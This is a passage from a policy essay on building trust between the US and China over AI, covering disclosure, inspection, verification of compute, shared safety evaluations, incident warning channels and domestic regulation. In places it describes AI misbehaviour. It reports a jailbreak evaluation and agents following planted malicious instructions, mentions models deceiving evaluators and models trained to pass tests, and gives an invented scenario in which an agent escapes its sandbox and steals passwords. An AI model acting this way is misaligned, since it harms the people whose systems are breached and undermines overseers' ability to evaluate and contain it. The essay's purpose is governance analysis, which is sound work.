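A state could tell its rival about its training runs, which satellites cannot observe, even if it had not agreed to slow down. The rival might then trust the state more, or it might need less trust because it would have early warning of dangerous developments. Most disclosures do more to reduce the need for trust than to increase trust.

### What a state could disclose

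| Fact | What it shows about capability | What it shows about intentions | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the run | A new model may be ready within months | Little, unless the state gives notice before the run starts | The timing of a product or weapon |
| Computing power | Roughly how capable the model may be | Little | The size of a lead, or a weakness |
| Location | How much more the site could do | A little, if the site is on a military base | A target for sabotage |
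| Purpose | Little | A lot, if true | Military plans |
| Safety results | Dangerous abilities the model has | Whether the government takes the dangers seriously | Flaws that an attacker could use |
| Planned use | Who will have the model, and when | A lot, if true | Military plans |

The facts most relevant to intentions are the hardest to check. A government can say that a model is for medical research and hand it to the air force a year later, so stating a purpose does little to reassure rivals. Training data offers a partial check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states could restrict military models by limiting the use of weapons data in training. But it adds that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military applications, and its methods cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

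The timing of a disclosure about capability can also reveal something about intentions. A state that announces a large training run three months before it begins gives its rival time to respond, which a government planning a surprise would want to avoid. The state gives up much less if it announces the run after the model is finished.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why people with private information may reveal all of it voluntarily. Suppose a training run is equally likely to be size 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a rival reacts more harshly the larger it thinks the run is. If every state kept quiet, the rival would assume the average, 3. States with runs of size 1 or 2 would therefore gain by proving their size. The undisclosed runs would then average 4, so a state with a run of 3 would disclose its size too, followed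 by a state with a run of 4. Only runs of size 5 would remain undisclosed, and the rival could infer their size from the state's silence.

According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, the argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the audience knows that the other party has the information. The information must also be verifiable, which rules out intentions. At best, rivals would infer from a state's silence that it had a large training run, not that it was expansionist.

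Developers often have innocent reasons for secrecy about AI. Describing a training run in detail may give away methods that took years to find, and evidence detailed enough to convince a rival may help it steal the model's weights. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a similar problem, in which a seller tests a product and the test is occasionally inconclusive. Sellers with bad results then stay silent along with those who have no result, so buyers can no longer assume the worst about a silent seller.

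Suppose a government puts the probability that a rival is security-seeking, rather than expansionist, at 0.4. If 5 per cent of security-seeking states and 90 per cent of expansionist ones would keep a training run secret, silence should reduce that probability to about 0.04. If fear of theft would keep 60 per cent of security-seeking states silent, it should fall only to 0.31. Disclosure in this second case would still raise it to 0.73, because security-seeking states would be four times as likely to disclose as expansionist ones (40 per cent against 10 per cent). A government can therefore give a rival credit for openness without treating secrecy as proof of expansionist aims.

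Governments also differ in what they want to hide. A state might hide a strong AI programme to keep rivals from preparing countermeasures, or a weak one because its allies rely on its protection. As an example of the second motive, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British officials between the world wars who opposed arms inspections because these would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard" and lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

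In the simple laboratory games of *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their predictions were correct on average. Receivers apparently did not punish silence enough to force full disclosure. Governments sometimes make the opposite mistake and are too suspicious of silence.

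Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting the regime. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this danger to Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened.

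That may be too confident about the war, but their account of the obstruction is persuasive. It also shows that inspection may not reveal intentions. Complete access would have shown correctly that Iraq had no such weapons, but an observer who took this as proof of peaceful aims would have been wrong, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

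Coe and Vaynman think the Iraqi problem is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and another decides whether to trust an agreement that forbids it. For the agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspection revealed only cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more inspection.

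The inter-war naval treaties needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could count them in the dockyards. Limits on air forces failed because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and the inspections needed to tell the difference would have exposed too much. A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a battleship under construction, but, as with an aircraft factory, it is hard to tell whether its output is for civilian or military use.

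Suppose a host state promises to keep every training run at one data centre below an agreed size for a year, and a rival wants to check. On the scale used earlier, each state gets 1 if the agreement holds and 0 if they race. A host that cheats gets e if nobody notices and 0 if the rival catches it. If d is the chance of being caught, the host does at least as well by complying when

(1 − d)e ≤ 1, or d ≥ 1 − 1/e

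For an expansionist host with e = 3, inspection must catch cheating at least 67 per cent of the time. The host must also consider what the inspecting state could gain by misusing its access. If that gain is above 1, the inspecting state would rather steal the model or sabotage the site than keep the agreement. The figures in the table are invented.

| Access to the data centre | Chance of catching a forbidden run | Inspecting state's gain from misusing access | Result if e = 3 |
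|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 0.15 | 0.1 | The host cheats |
| Sealed monitors that report only whether the host kept the cap | 0.75 | 0.5 | The agreement holds |
| Visits to the halls, power supply and activity logs | 0.85 | 1.4 | The host refuses |
| Full access to code, weights and staff | 0.95 | 3 | The host refuses |

Visitors who walk through the data halls learn where the power and cooling enter, and therefore what to destroy in an attack. Inspectors can learn from activity logs how the host trains its models. Someone with access to the code and staff may be able to copy the weights, which would give the inspecting state the model without the cost of training it.

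If a lead in AI would be close to decisive, so that e = 10, inspection must catch cheating 90 per cent of the time. Only full access achieves that rate, but it is unsafe for the host, so no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about weapons, arguing that monitoring has to be closer when a successful cheat would shift the balance of power more. Inspection is therefore least likely to be acceptable for the AI systems that governments fear most.

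Better design can reduce the trade-off. In the first round of INF Treaty negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. For the second round, it devised inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles. Both governments could accept this, although the Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

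The equivalent for AI would be a monitor that reports only whether a run exceeded the cap. A host could also build its data centres on sites that hold few other secrets, which would make them safer to open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military installations for this reason. Separation protects military secrets but not the model itself, which is probably the most valuable secret in the building.

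A third party could inspect instead and report only whether the host had complied. Both states would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a party.

### Accepting inspection as a signal

A state's agreement to inspection can inform its rival before any inspector arrives. Honest and dishonest states both risk leaking secrets if they agree, but only a state with something to hide also risks being caught. Agreement is therefore informative to the extent that the inspection could detect what a state might hide.

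In the example above, an expansionist host would accept satellite images and cheat, for an expected payoff of 0.85 × 3, or 2.55. With sealed monitors, cheating would bring only 0.75, so the same host would accept the monitors and comply. The inspecting state would be safer with the monitors, but it would learn nothing about the host's type.

Accepting an inspection is stronger evidence that a state is security-seeking when an expansionist would have good reason to refuse. An expansionist might be hiding a secret training run at the site, or it might be far enough ahead to expect a payoff of more than 1 from an open race. Suppose 60 per cent of security-seeking states would accept a demanding inspection and the rest would refuse for fear of spies. Suppose also that 60 per cent of expansionists would accept if they had no secret run to protect, but half of those do have one. Only 30 per cent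 of expansionists then accept, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and acceptance raises trust from 0.4 to 0.57.

How much an inspection reveals depends on its terms. Permanent access or visits at short notice leave little time to hide evidence, whereas a tour arranged two months ahead reveals almost nothing. A proposal to inspect the other side is also weak evidence of good intentions if the proposer would refuse the same terms. American policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal for anytime, anywhere inspections, because Soviet inspectors would have learned too much about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

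Moscow's later acceptance of inspections was better evidence of its intentions. Soviet political leaders decided that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and they overruled it. If Bowen is right that Americans believe Soviet leaders who act against a powerful group at home, this decision should have impressed Washington. But the leaders' reasoning also suggests that they thought they were giving up little of military value.

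A carefully designed inspection procedure can also make refusal informative. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may presume that a state is in violation if it refuses to cooperate. That presumption would have misled them in Iraq, where refusal had another explanation. The presumption is more reasonable once both states have agreed on a procedure that protects the host's secrets, because the host then has few innocent reasons to turn inspectors away. Refusal also warns the rival immediately, which is useful even if the host was sincere when it signed and later changed its mind.

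### Showing one site and hiding another

An expansionist state could open one data centre to inspectors and do the forbidden work elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected, so monitoring is only as strong as its weakest part. If every expansionist uses a hidden site, a clean inspection of the declared site is equally likely whether or not the state is expansionist. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the inspection should not change rivals' trust.

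Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how large a hidden site could be. They measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. They think nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding its sites, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

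The danger from a hidden site depends on the computing cap it would break. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, a plausible sustained rate for an H100, 100,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A run of 10²⁸ would take them nearly eight years. Undeclared sites of this size would therefore make a low cap meaningless but barely affect a high one. But better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so the cap would have to fall over time to keep covering dangerous models.

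### Would a rival believe a claim about computing power?

For now, a rival would have to rely mainly on people to check a state's claims at declared sites. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check them: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The last three depend on people and could provide some assurance with little preparation, but how much depends on the loyalty of those involved. A determined state could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), secure hardware for confirming such claims, including that a run stayed below a threshold, also still needs research and development.

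Power readings alone are weak evidence of how much computation an operator is running, because the same electricity can support a little energy-intensive computation or a lot of energy-efficient computation, and the operator controls which. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports that, in tests on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under observed conditions, and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions considered, the hidden share could be no more than about 6 per cent.

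The difference would determine whether a rival could believe State A's claim that it is keeping to its cap of 2 × 10²⁷ operations. A's data centre performs 10²¹ operations a second. If the percentages also applied to its chips, 41 per cent would allow a secret run of about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, larger than the run A had postponed. At 6 per cent, a year's secret run could reach only about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, just under the cap.

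Newer proposals would let rivals confirm more, but only where a state lets others install the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could confirm how much computing power and data a training run used and how large the model was, but acknowledges that they could not verify activity at data centres without them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what a declared cluster does, but does not cover undeclared computing. A rival could therefore reasonably believe that a particular site had done no forbidden run well before it could believe the same of the whole country.

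### What rivals can learn today

States learn much of what they know about each other's AI capacity from information that companies and officials released for other reasons. The research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it identified hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and it could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It listed about 1.1 million of the rest under "China" without naming a company, though intelligence agencies presumably know more.

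Developers also publish safety results for some of their models, which rival governments can read. But a company that files for a building permit or publishes test results to win customers would do so whatever its government wanted, so these disclosures are about equally likely whether that government's intentions are hostile or not. Executive Order 14110 for a time required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the reports went to the US government, so they gave China little evidence of American intentions either.

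The public commitments between the US and Chinese governments are about talking to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported one such agreement in September. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Neither report describes a duty to disclose training runs. The governments may exchange such information privately, where outsiders cannot judge it. If they do not, their silence is weak evidence of what either wants, since both have models worth stealing and neither has been offered a proven way to open a data centre without exposing those models.

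## Shared safety evaluations and incident warnings

Governments that will not open their data centres to each other may still be willing to compare how they test AI models, or to warn each other when a model does something dangerous. Most such exchanges reveal little about intentions, but they can stop a cautious state from mistaking an accident or a difference in testing methods for hostility.

### What a safety evaluation measures

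A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm. Testers may examine what the model can do, such as break into a computer network. They may also try to persuade it to comply with requests it would normally refuse, or give it tools and see whether it stays within its permissions. They run the model many times on each task, score the results and compare them with a level they have judged dangerous.

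A model's score on a safety evaluation depends heavily on the test method. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 10 per cent of attempts. Testers who allow it one attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent, while testers who allow it 20 attempts and count any success will report about 88 per cent. Both figures are correct, but two governments that exchanged only these figures might each suspect the other of lying.

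A low score may also mean that the testers failed to draw out an ability, or that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law, lists models that deceive evaluators among its risks, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

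### Five forms of sharing

The table ranks forms of sharing from the cheapest to the most costly.

| Form | What a state gives up | What its rival learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Officials' time | How the state describes risks | The same word hides a disagreement |
| Exchanged methods | Some expertise | What the state tests for, and how well | The rival trains its models to pass |
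| Parallel tests of public models | Staff time | Whether both get the same result | The results become propaganda |
| Exchanged results on its own models | Evidence of strengths and flaws | Dangerous abilities, and roughly who is ahead | The state reports selectively |
| Access to an unreleased model | Control of a valuable secret | How the model performs on tasks the rival chooses | The rival copies its abilities |

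A state's willingness to talk about vocabulary or methods is almost no evidence about its intentions (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because an expansionist state also benefits from knowing how its rival thinks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn as much about Washington.

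Shared safety evaluations and incident warnings are useful mainly against the private misreadings that, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, can keep two security-seeking states in conflict. Officials who have already compared terms and methods are more likely to notice a misreading, and they know whom to ask about it.

Exchanging methods carries more risk. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If "best practices" includes the test questions, a developer can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Suppose a test contains 200 requests for help with cyberattacks and a model refuses 70 per cent of them. If its developer trains it on all 200, it may refuse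 98 per cent of them but refuse other requests no more often than before. A tester who shares only 100 will see a refusal rate of 98 per cent on those and about 70 per cent on the rest, and can tell from the gap that the model was trained on the shared questions.

Sharing can also help a rival in ways unrelated to cheating. A method for finding out why a model disobeys instructions will also help make a military model more reliable. Governments should therefore be more willing to share methods for detecting dangerous abilities than methods for making models reliable, though the two often overlap.

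A government reveals more about its intentions when it shares results on its own unreleased models. One that planned to surprise its rival with a new cyberweapon would not want to report that a model was good at breaking into networks. Suppose 50 per cent of security-seeking states would share such results, but only 20 per cent of expansionist ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and sharing raises trust from 0.4 to about 0.63. But the rival cannot easily tell whether the results are complete. If expansionists could pass off results from a weakened version of the model as results from the full one, and 45 per cent of them therefore shared something, trust would rise only to about 0.43.

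Access to the model itself would make this deception harder, but it would also force one side to reveal a secret. If the tester runs the model on its own computers, it can copy the weights. If the developer runs it, the developer sees every question, including those that show what the tester knows about biological weapons or network defences. A neutral machine that hid the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer would solve this, but both governments would have to trust the machine.

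A tester may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation, in which a developer collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns". Beijing called the accusation groundless. If the US government believes it, however, it is unlikely to let Chinese testers question an unreleased American model thousands of times. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour an exchange of technical practices but also oppose offering access to American models.

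### What the two countries share now

Governments that already trust each other have done the most joint testing. The United States, eight other countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. China was not a founding member, and reports on the 2026 dialogue do not mention it joining the network.

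Because anyone can download Llama, the exercise exposed no secrets. American and Chinese institutes could do the same with one open model from each country. They would agree on a method, test separately and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the reason before a disagreement arose over a more important model.

Both countries have also taken part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each nominated an expert to the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. China Daily notes that the 2026 edition highlights China's safety framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests using the report's three categories of risk in the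 official dialogue: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks.

None of this is strong evidence of either government's aims. A state gives up almost nothing by nominating a professor to a panel, and Washington's refusal to back the second edition probably reflects its attitude to international AI governance more than any wish to dominate.

### Testing a rival's model without its consent

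The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models without asking their developers for permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

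These findings are useful to anyone who runs the model, and Chinese regulators could have used them too. But CAISI also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An official in Beijing could reasonably see the publication as an attempt to promote American products.

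American and Chinese testers also have unequal access to each other's models. Many leading Chinese models have public weights, so American testers can examine them in private for as long as they like. Most leading American models do not have public weights, and Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China. A Chinese institute would therefore struggle to test American models in the same way.

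If a rival first learns of an unrequested test from a press release, it will see the test more as an accusation than as reassurance. The tester could send the findings to the developer and its government a few weeks before publication, as security researchers often do with software flaws, and leave political content out of the safety score. It could also publish equally damaging findings about its own country's models. This would be the most informative step, because a government using evaluations as propaganda would be reluctant to take it.

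### Liu Chong's proposal for shared terms

On 28 September 2026 Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), published a proposal for the dialogue. CICIR has links to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese account of the proposal, Liu thinks AI is changing too quickly to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He suggests that the two countries track how risks change and agree on a level of response to each.

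He wants governments, companies and researchers on both sides to agree on how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to adopt the other's policies or share model parameters or core technology. The aim is a minimum of cooperation that can continue as competition grows.

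The question about incidents is the most urgent. Suppose an American company's agent probes a Chinese server but does not get in. If Washington counts only successful break-ins as incidents but Beijing also counts attempts, Washington will not report the probe, and Beijing may conclude that Washington is hiding something. An agreed definition prevents that dispute without requiring either side to trust the other more.

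Agreement on when to stop training would be much harder, because it comes close to a promise of restraint. The two countries also disagree about how near the danger is. Kyle Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that American companies think AI may soon improve itself faster than people can control, while Chinese companies think this is a long way off. Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders and chatbots that could stir up unrest. So both sides could sign a text about "dangerous autonomy" and mean different things by it.

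The American and Chinese governments gave different accounts of the September summit. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "superintelligence", while Beijing said only that it respected the American choice of term.

Liu can build on earlier work. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to CISS. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the official dialogue also find a way to define urgent safety concerns. Getting the officials who would send and receive warnings to use the definitions is harder.

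The proposal is weak evidence of China's intentions because Liu also calls on American companies to disclose more about their closed models, which would help China whatever its intentions. The institute's link to the security ministry makes it more likely that officials have read the proposal, but it will also make some Americans suspicious of the proposal.

### Designing an incident warning system

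The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have published little about how it will work, but experts interviewed by VOA, a US government broadcaster, described much of what it would need.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, begins with domestic reporting. A government cannot warn a rival about an incident that its own companies have not disclosed, so each country first needs a rule requiring major developers to report serious incidents. The rule needs a deadline and probably some legal protection for firms that report promptly, since a company that expects a lawsuit will delay.

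The two countries then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning, but it could also produce so many notices that officials stop reading them. Limiting notices to serious harm would keep their number low, though some might arrive after the harm had occurred.

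Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of an incident involving nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Her distinction is important but hard to apply at first, because whoever receives a warning may not know which kind of incident it describes.

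Disease control offers a more precise model for the threshold. Yang (2026) compares AI risk to disease in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

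An AI version could replace the question about travel and trade with one about whether the other country might mistake the incident for an attack. If an agent entered a foreign hospital's network and did no damage, the incident would qualify because it crossed a border and looks like an attack. If a model deceived its testers inside a sealed laboratory, the incident would be unusual but might meet none of the other conditions, in which case the government would not have to report it. This is a gap, because such deception may be an early sign of something worse. But governments will probably not report laboratory findings that reveal how advanced their models are, and a narrower rule would be better than one they routinely break.

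Triolo expects that the channel would also need technical staff, perhaps within existing safety institutes or new regulators. They would need to be on duty at all hours, able to read computer logs and practised in using the agreed terms. Li Yan, another CICIR researcher, suggests in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善* cooperation on scenario exercises for extreme risks as well as on notification. An exercise could reveal, before a real incident does, that the two sides interpret a term differently.

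Triolo adds that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A warning should contain what the receiver needs to defend itself, such as the affected machines and the signs of intrusion, and leave out the model's weights and training details. The receiver should promise not to use the warning as grounds for sanctions or publicity. When South Africa alerted the world to the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries responded within days by banning travellers from southern Africa.

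Punishing a state for reporting an incident can discourage it from reporting the next one. Suppose a state loses 1 if it reports an incident and 5 if it stays silent and its rival finds out, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. Its expected loss from silence is 1.5, so it reports. If the rival's punishment raises the loss from reporting to 2, the state does better by staying silent.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected to AI commitments with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". This objection is much weaker against incident warnings than against a training cap, because a country warned of an intruder in its network can check for itself.

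### A hypothetical notification

The details of this example are invented. On a Monday, a company in State A is testing an AI agent's ability to find software flaws.

1. At 02:00 engineers notice that the agent has escaped its test environment and connected to a port operator in State B. They shut it down at 02:40.
2. At 08:00 the company reports the incident to A's safety institute, within the 12 hours that A's law allows.
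3. At 09:00 B's own defenders find an intruder in the port's network and trace it to A. B's navy uses the port, so they suspect that A is preparing an attack.
4. By 12:00 the institute's staff have confirmed from the logs that the agent took passwords from three machines. The incident crossed a border and looks like an attack, so it meets the threshold.
5. At 13:00 A sends B a written notice. It identifies the three machines, explains how the agent got in and says when the company shut it down. It also says what A does not yet know and promises an update at 21:00.
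6. At 13:30 B acknowledges the notice. At 20:00 it replies that it has secured the three machines and found signs of an intruder on a fourth, and asks whether the agent reached that one too.

B has to decide whether the intrusion was an accident. A's claim that it was is weak evidence, since a government caught spying would say the same. The list of machines and the method of entry are more convincing because B can use them to shut A out of the port, and A would want to keep that access only if it had been spying.

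Suppose B thinks at 09:00 that an accident and a deliberate operation are equally likely. B expects A to send a prompt, complete notice after 80 per cent of accidents and 10 per cent of deliberate operations. If the notice arrives, B's estimate of the chance of an accident rises from 50 to about 89 per cent. If A has sent nothing by Tuesday, the estimate falls to about 18 per cent, and B may start planning to retaliate.

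A's silence would be weaker evidence of an attack if A had no reporting law. Suppose A's government would then hear about only half of all accidents in time, so that a complete notice follows 40 per cent of them. If no notice arrives, B should put the chance of an accident at 0.4 rather than treat the silence as near-proof of an attack, because A's officials may not know about an accident. Domestic reporting therefore makes a warning more likely after an accident, but it also gives B more reason to suspect an attack if A fails to send one.

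Even a perfect notice should hardly change B's view of what A wants in the long run, because an expansionist A would also prefer not to fight a war over a company's mistake.

A false report could do more damage than a late one. Suppose A reports that the danger is over, but the agent left a program running on one of B's machines. B will see the program and may think A is lying. A could have avoided this by saying only that it had shut down every copy of the agent under its control. If B decides that A would send a complete-looking notice after 40 per cent of deliberate operations instead of 10 per cent, A's next warning will raise B's estimate of the probability that the incident was an accident from 0.5 to only about 0.67.

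A warning may also describe something that never happened. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV News, recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer discovered the error on a further review. If A's institute relied on an AI summary of the logs, it might tell B to shut down a port for no reason, and B might suspect a trick to disrupt its navy. People should check the original logs before they send a warning, even if that takes an hour.

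B's response to the notice also affects how A judges B. If B did not acknowledge the notice, A could not tell whether B was investigating, was preparing to retaliate or had never received it. An immediate acknowledgement removes some of that doubt without revealing what B's defenders can detect. B's later question about a fourth machine reveals something about their abilities, but it also tests A's honesty. If A checks and finds that its agent reached that machine, it should say so and correct its first notice. If A does not answer, B may suspect that the fourth machine was the real target.

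## Domestic AI regulation as evidence of sincere concern

A government that regulates its own AI companies takes less of a risk than one that pauses training or admits foreign inspectors, because most of the benefits and drawbacks of regulation don't depend on what its rival does. In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026), the political scientists Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus argue that domestic choices can start to build trust between rivals who would find an arms cut too dangerous. Domestic AI rules might therefore help when trust is below the minimum that Kydd's two-round game requires. But the rules China and the United States have adopted so far reveal much less about their intentions than the theory allows.

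### Correlation and independence

A rival can infer a state's foreign aims from a domestic choice only if the two are correlated, meaning that security-seeking states want to make that choice more often than expansionist ones do. Most domestic policies, such as speed limits, are not correlated with foreign aims. A moderate correlation is enough, though a rival learns more from a stronger one. In earlier survey experiments, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus found that many domestic choices affect a leader's reputation abroad, but those experiments concerned behaviour in crises rather than trustworthiness.

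The choice must also be independent, meaning that the state's payoff depends little on what its rival does. Arms cuts have very little independence, since a state that disarms alone may be attacked, while welfare reform has much more. Press freedom falls in between, because a foreign government could use a free press to spread propaganda.

Let β stand for independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to write the payoffs is to let a share β of the state's payoff be what it would get from a cooperative rival, whatever the rival actually does. The remaining 1 − β depends on the rival as before. A state that is certain its rival will defect then gets β − (1 − β)k from cooperating and βe from defecting, so it should cooperate when

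β ≥ k / (1 + k − e)

The right-hand side equals the trust threshold because independence protects a state from a hostile rival, just as trust leads it to expect a friendly one. With k = 1 and e = 0.5, the state needs independence of 2/3. The paper's example uses k = 0.9 and e = −0.1, which gives 0.45. If the state has some trust, p, it needs less independence, because the condition becomes p + (1 − p)β ≥ k / (1 + k − e). In the first example, a state with trust of 0.2 needs independence of only about 0.58, and the prospect of later cooperation lowers the requirement further.

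A security-seeking state whose choice is more independent has less to fear from its rival's response. It can also expect a security-seeking rival to be less afraid if that rival's choice is independent too. Once both choices are independent enough, the two states can begin to build trust even if each is almost sure that the other is expansionist.

Above the independence threshold, the first step in Kydd's game also has no upper limit, so a government can begin with a sweeping reform that foreigners cannot overlook. But even with independence, an expansionist still wants to be trusted, so the correlation has to be real.

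### Reforms in Moscow and Seoul

Goldfien and his co-authors use their model to reinterpret the end of the Cold War, tracing the first growth of trust to Gorbachev's domestic reforms rather than the INF Treaty. In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Secretary of State George Shultz said this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Censors allowed a film critical of Stalin, and new laws permitted private enterprise and then cooperatives.

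These reforms put the Soviet system at risk, but the West could do little to exploit them. They also seem to have changed minds in Washington. Jack Matlock, the senior Soviet expert on Reagan's National Security Council, thought that a new Soviet attitude to human rights did the most to persuade Shultz that the two governments had compatible goals.

The case is persuasive about the direction of the effect but less so about its timing. A senior CIA analyst recalled that sceptics could still expect a return to the old system until the second half of 1988, well after the treaty, when Gorbachev introduced political reforms and dismissed conservatives. As with the arms cuts, economic weakness could also explain the market reforms, since an expansionist leader with a failing economy might have tried them too. Allowing emigration was less independent of foreign incentives than it looks, because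 an American law of the 1970s tied trade privileges to it. The freer press and the political reforms are better evidence, because they weakened the Communist Party's control and brought no such direct reward from abroad.

The paper's other case shows that a reassuring policy need not be liberal. General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961. He had once had Communist ties, and American intelligence could not rule out that he was a Communist agent. The United States withheld recognition and support while Park suppressed Communists and pushed through economic reforms. By October the American ambassador was reporting that the regime "offers much hope", and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

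In the model, this is asymmetric trust-building. One state makes a domestic choice knowing that the other will not reciprocate at first, and the other cooperates later because of what it has learned. The first state must already trust the second to some degree, or it would have no reason to expect cooperation later.

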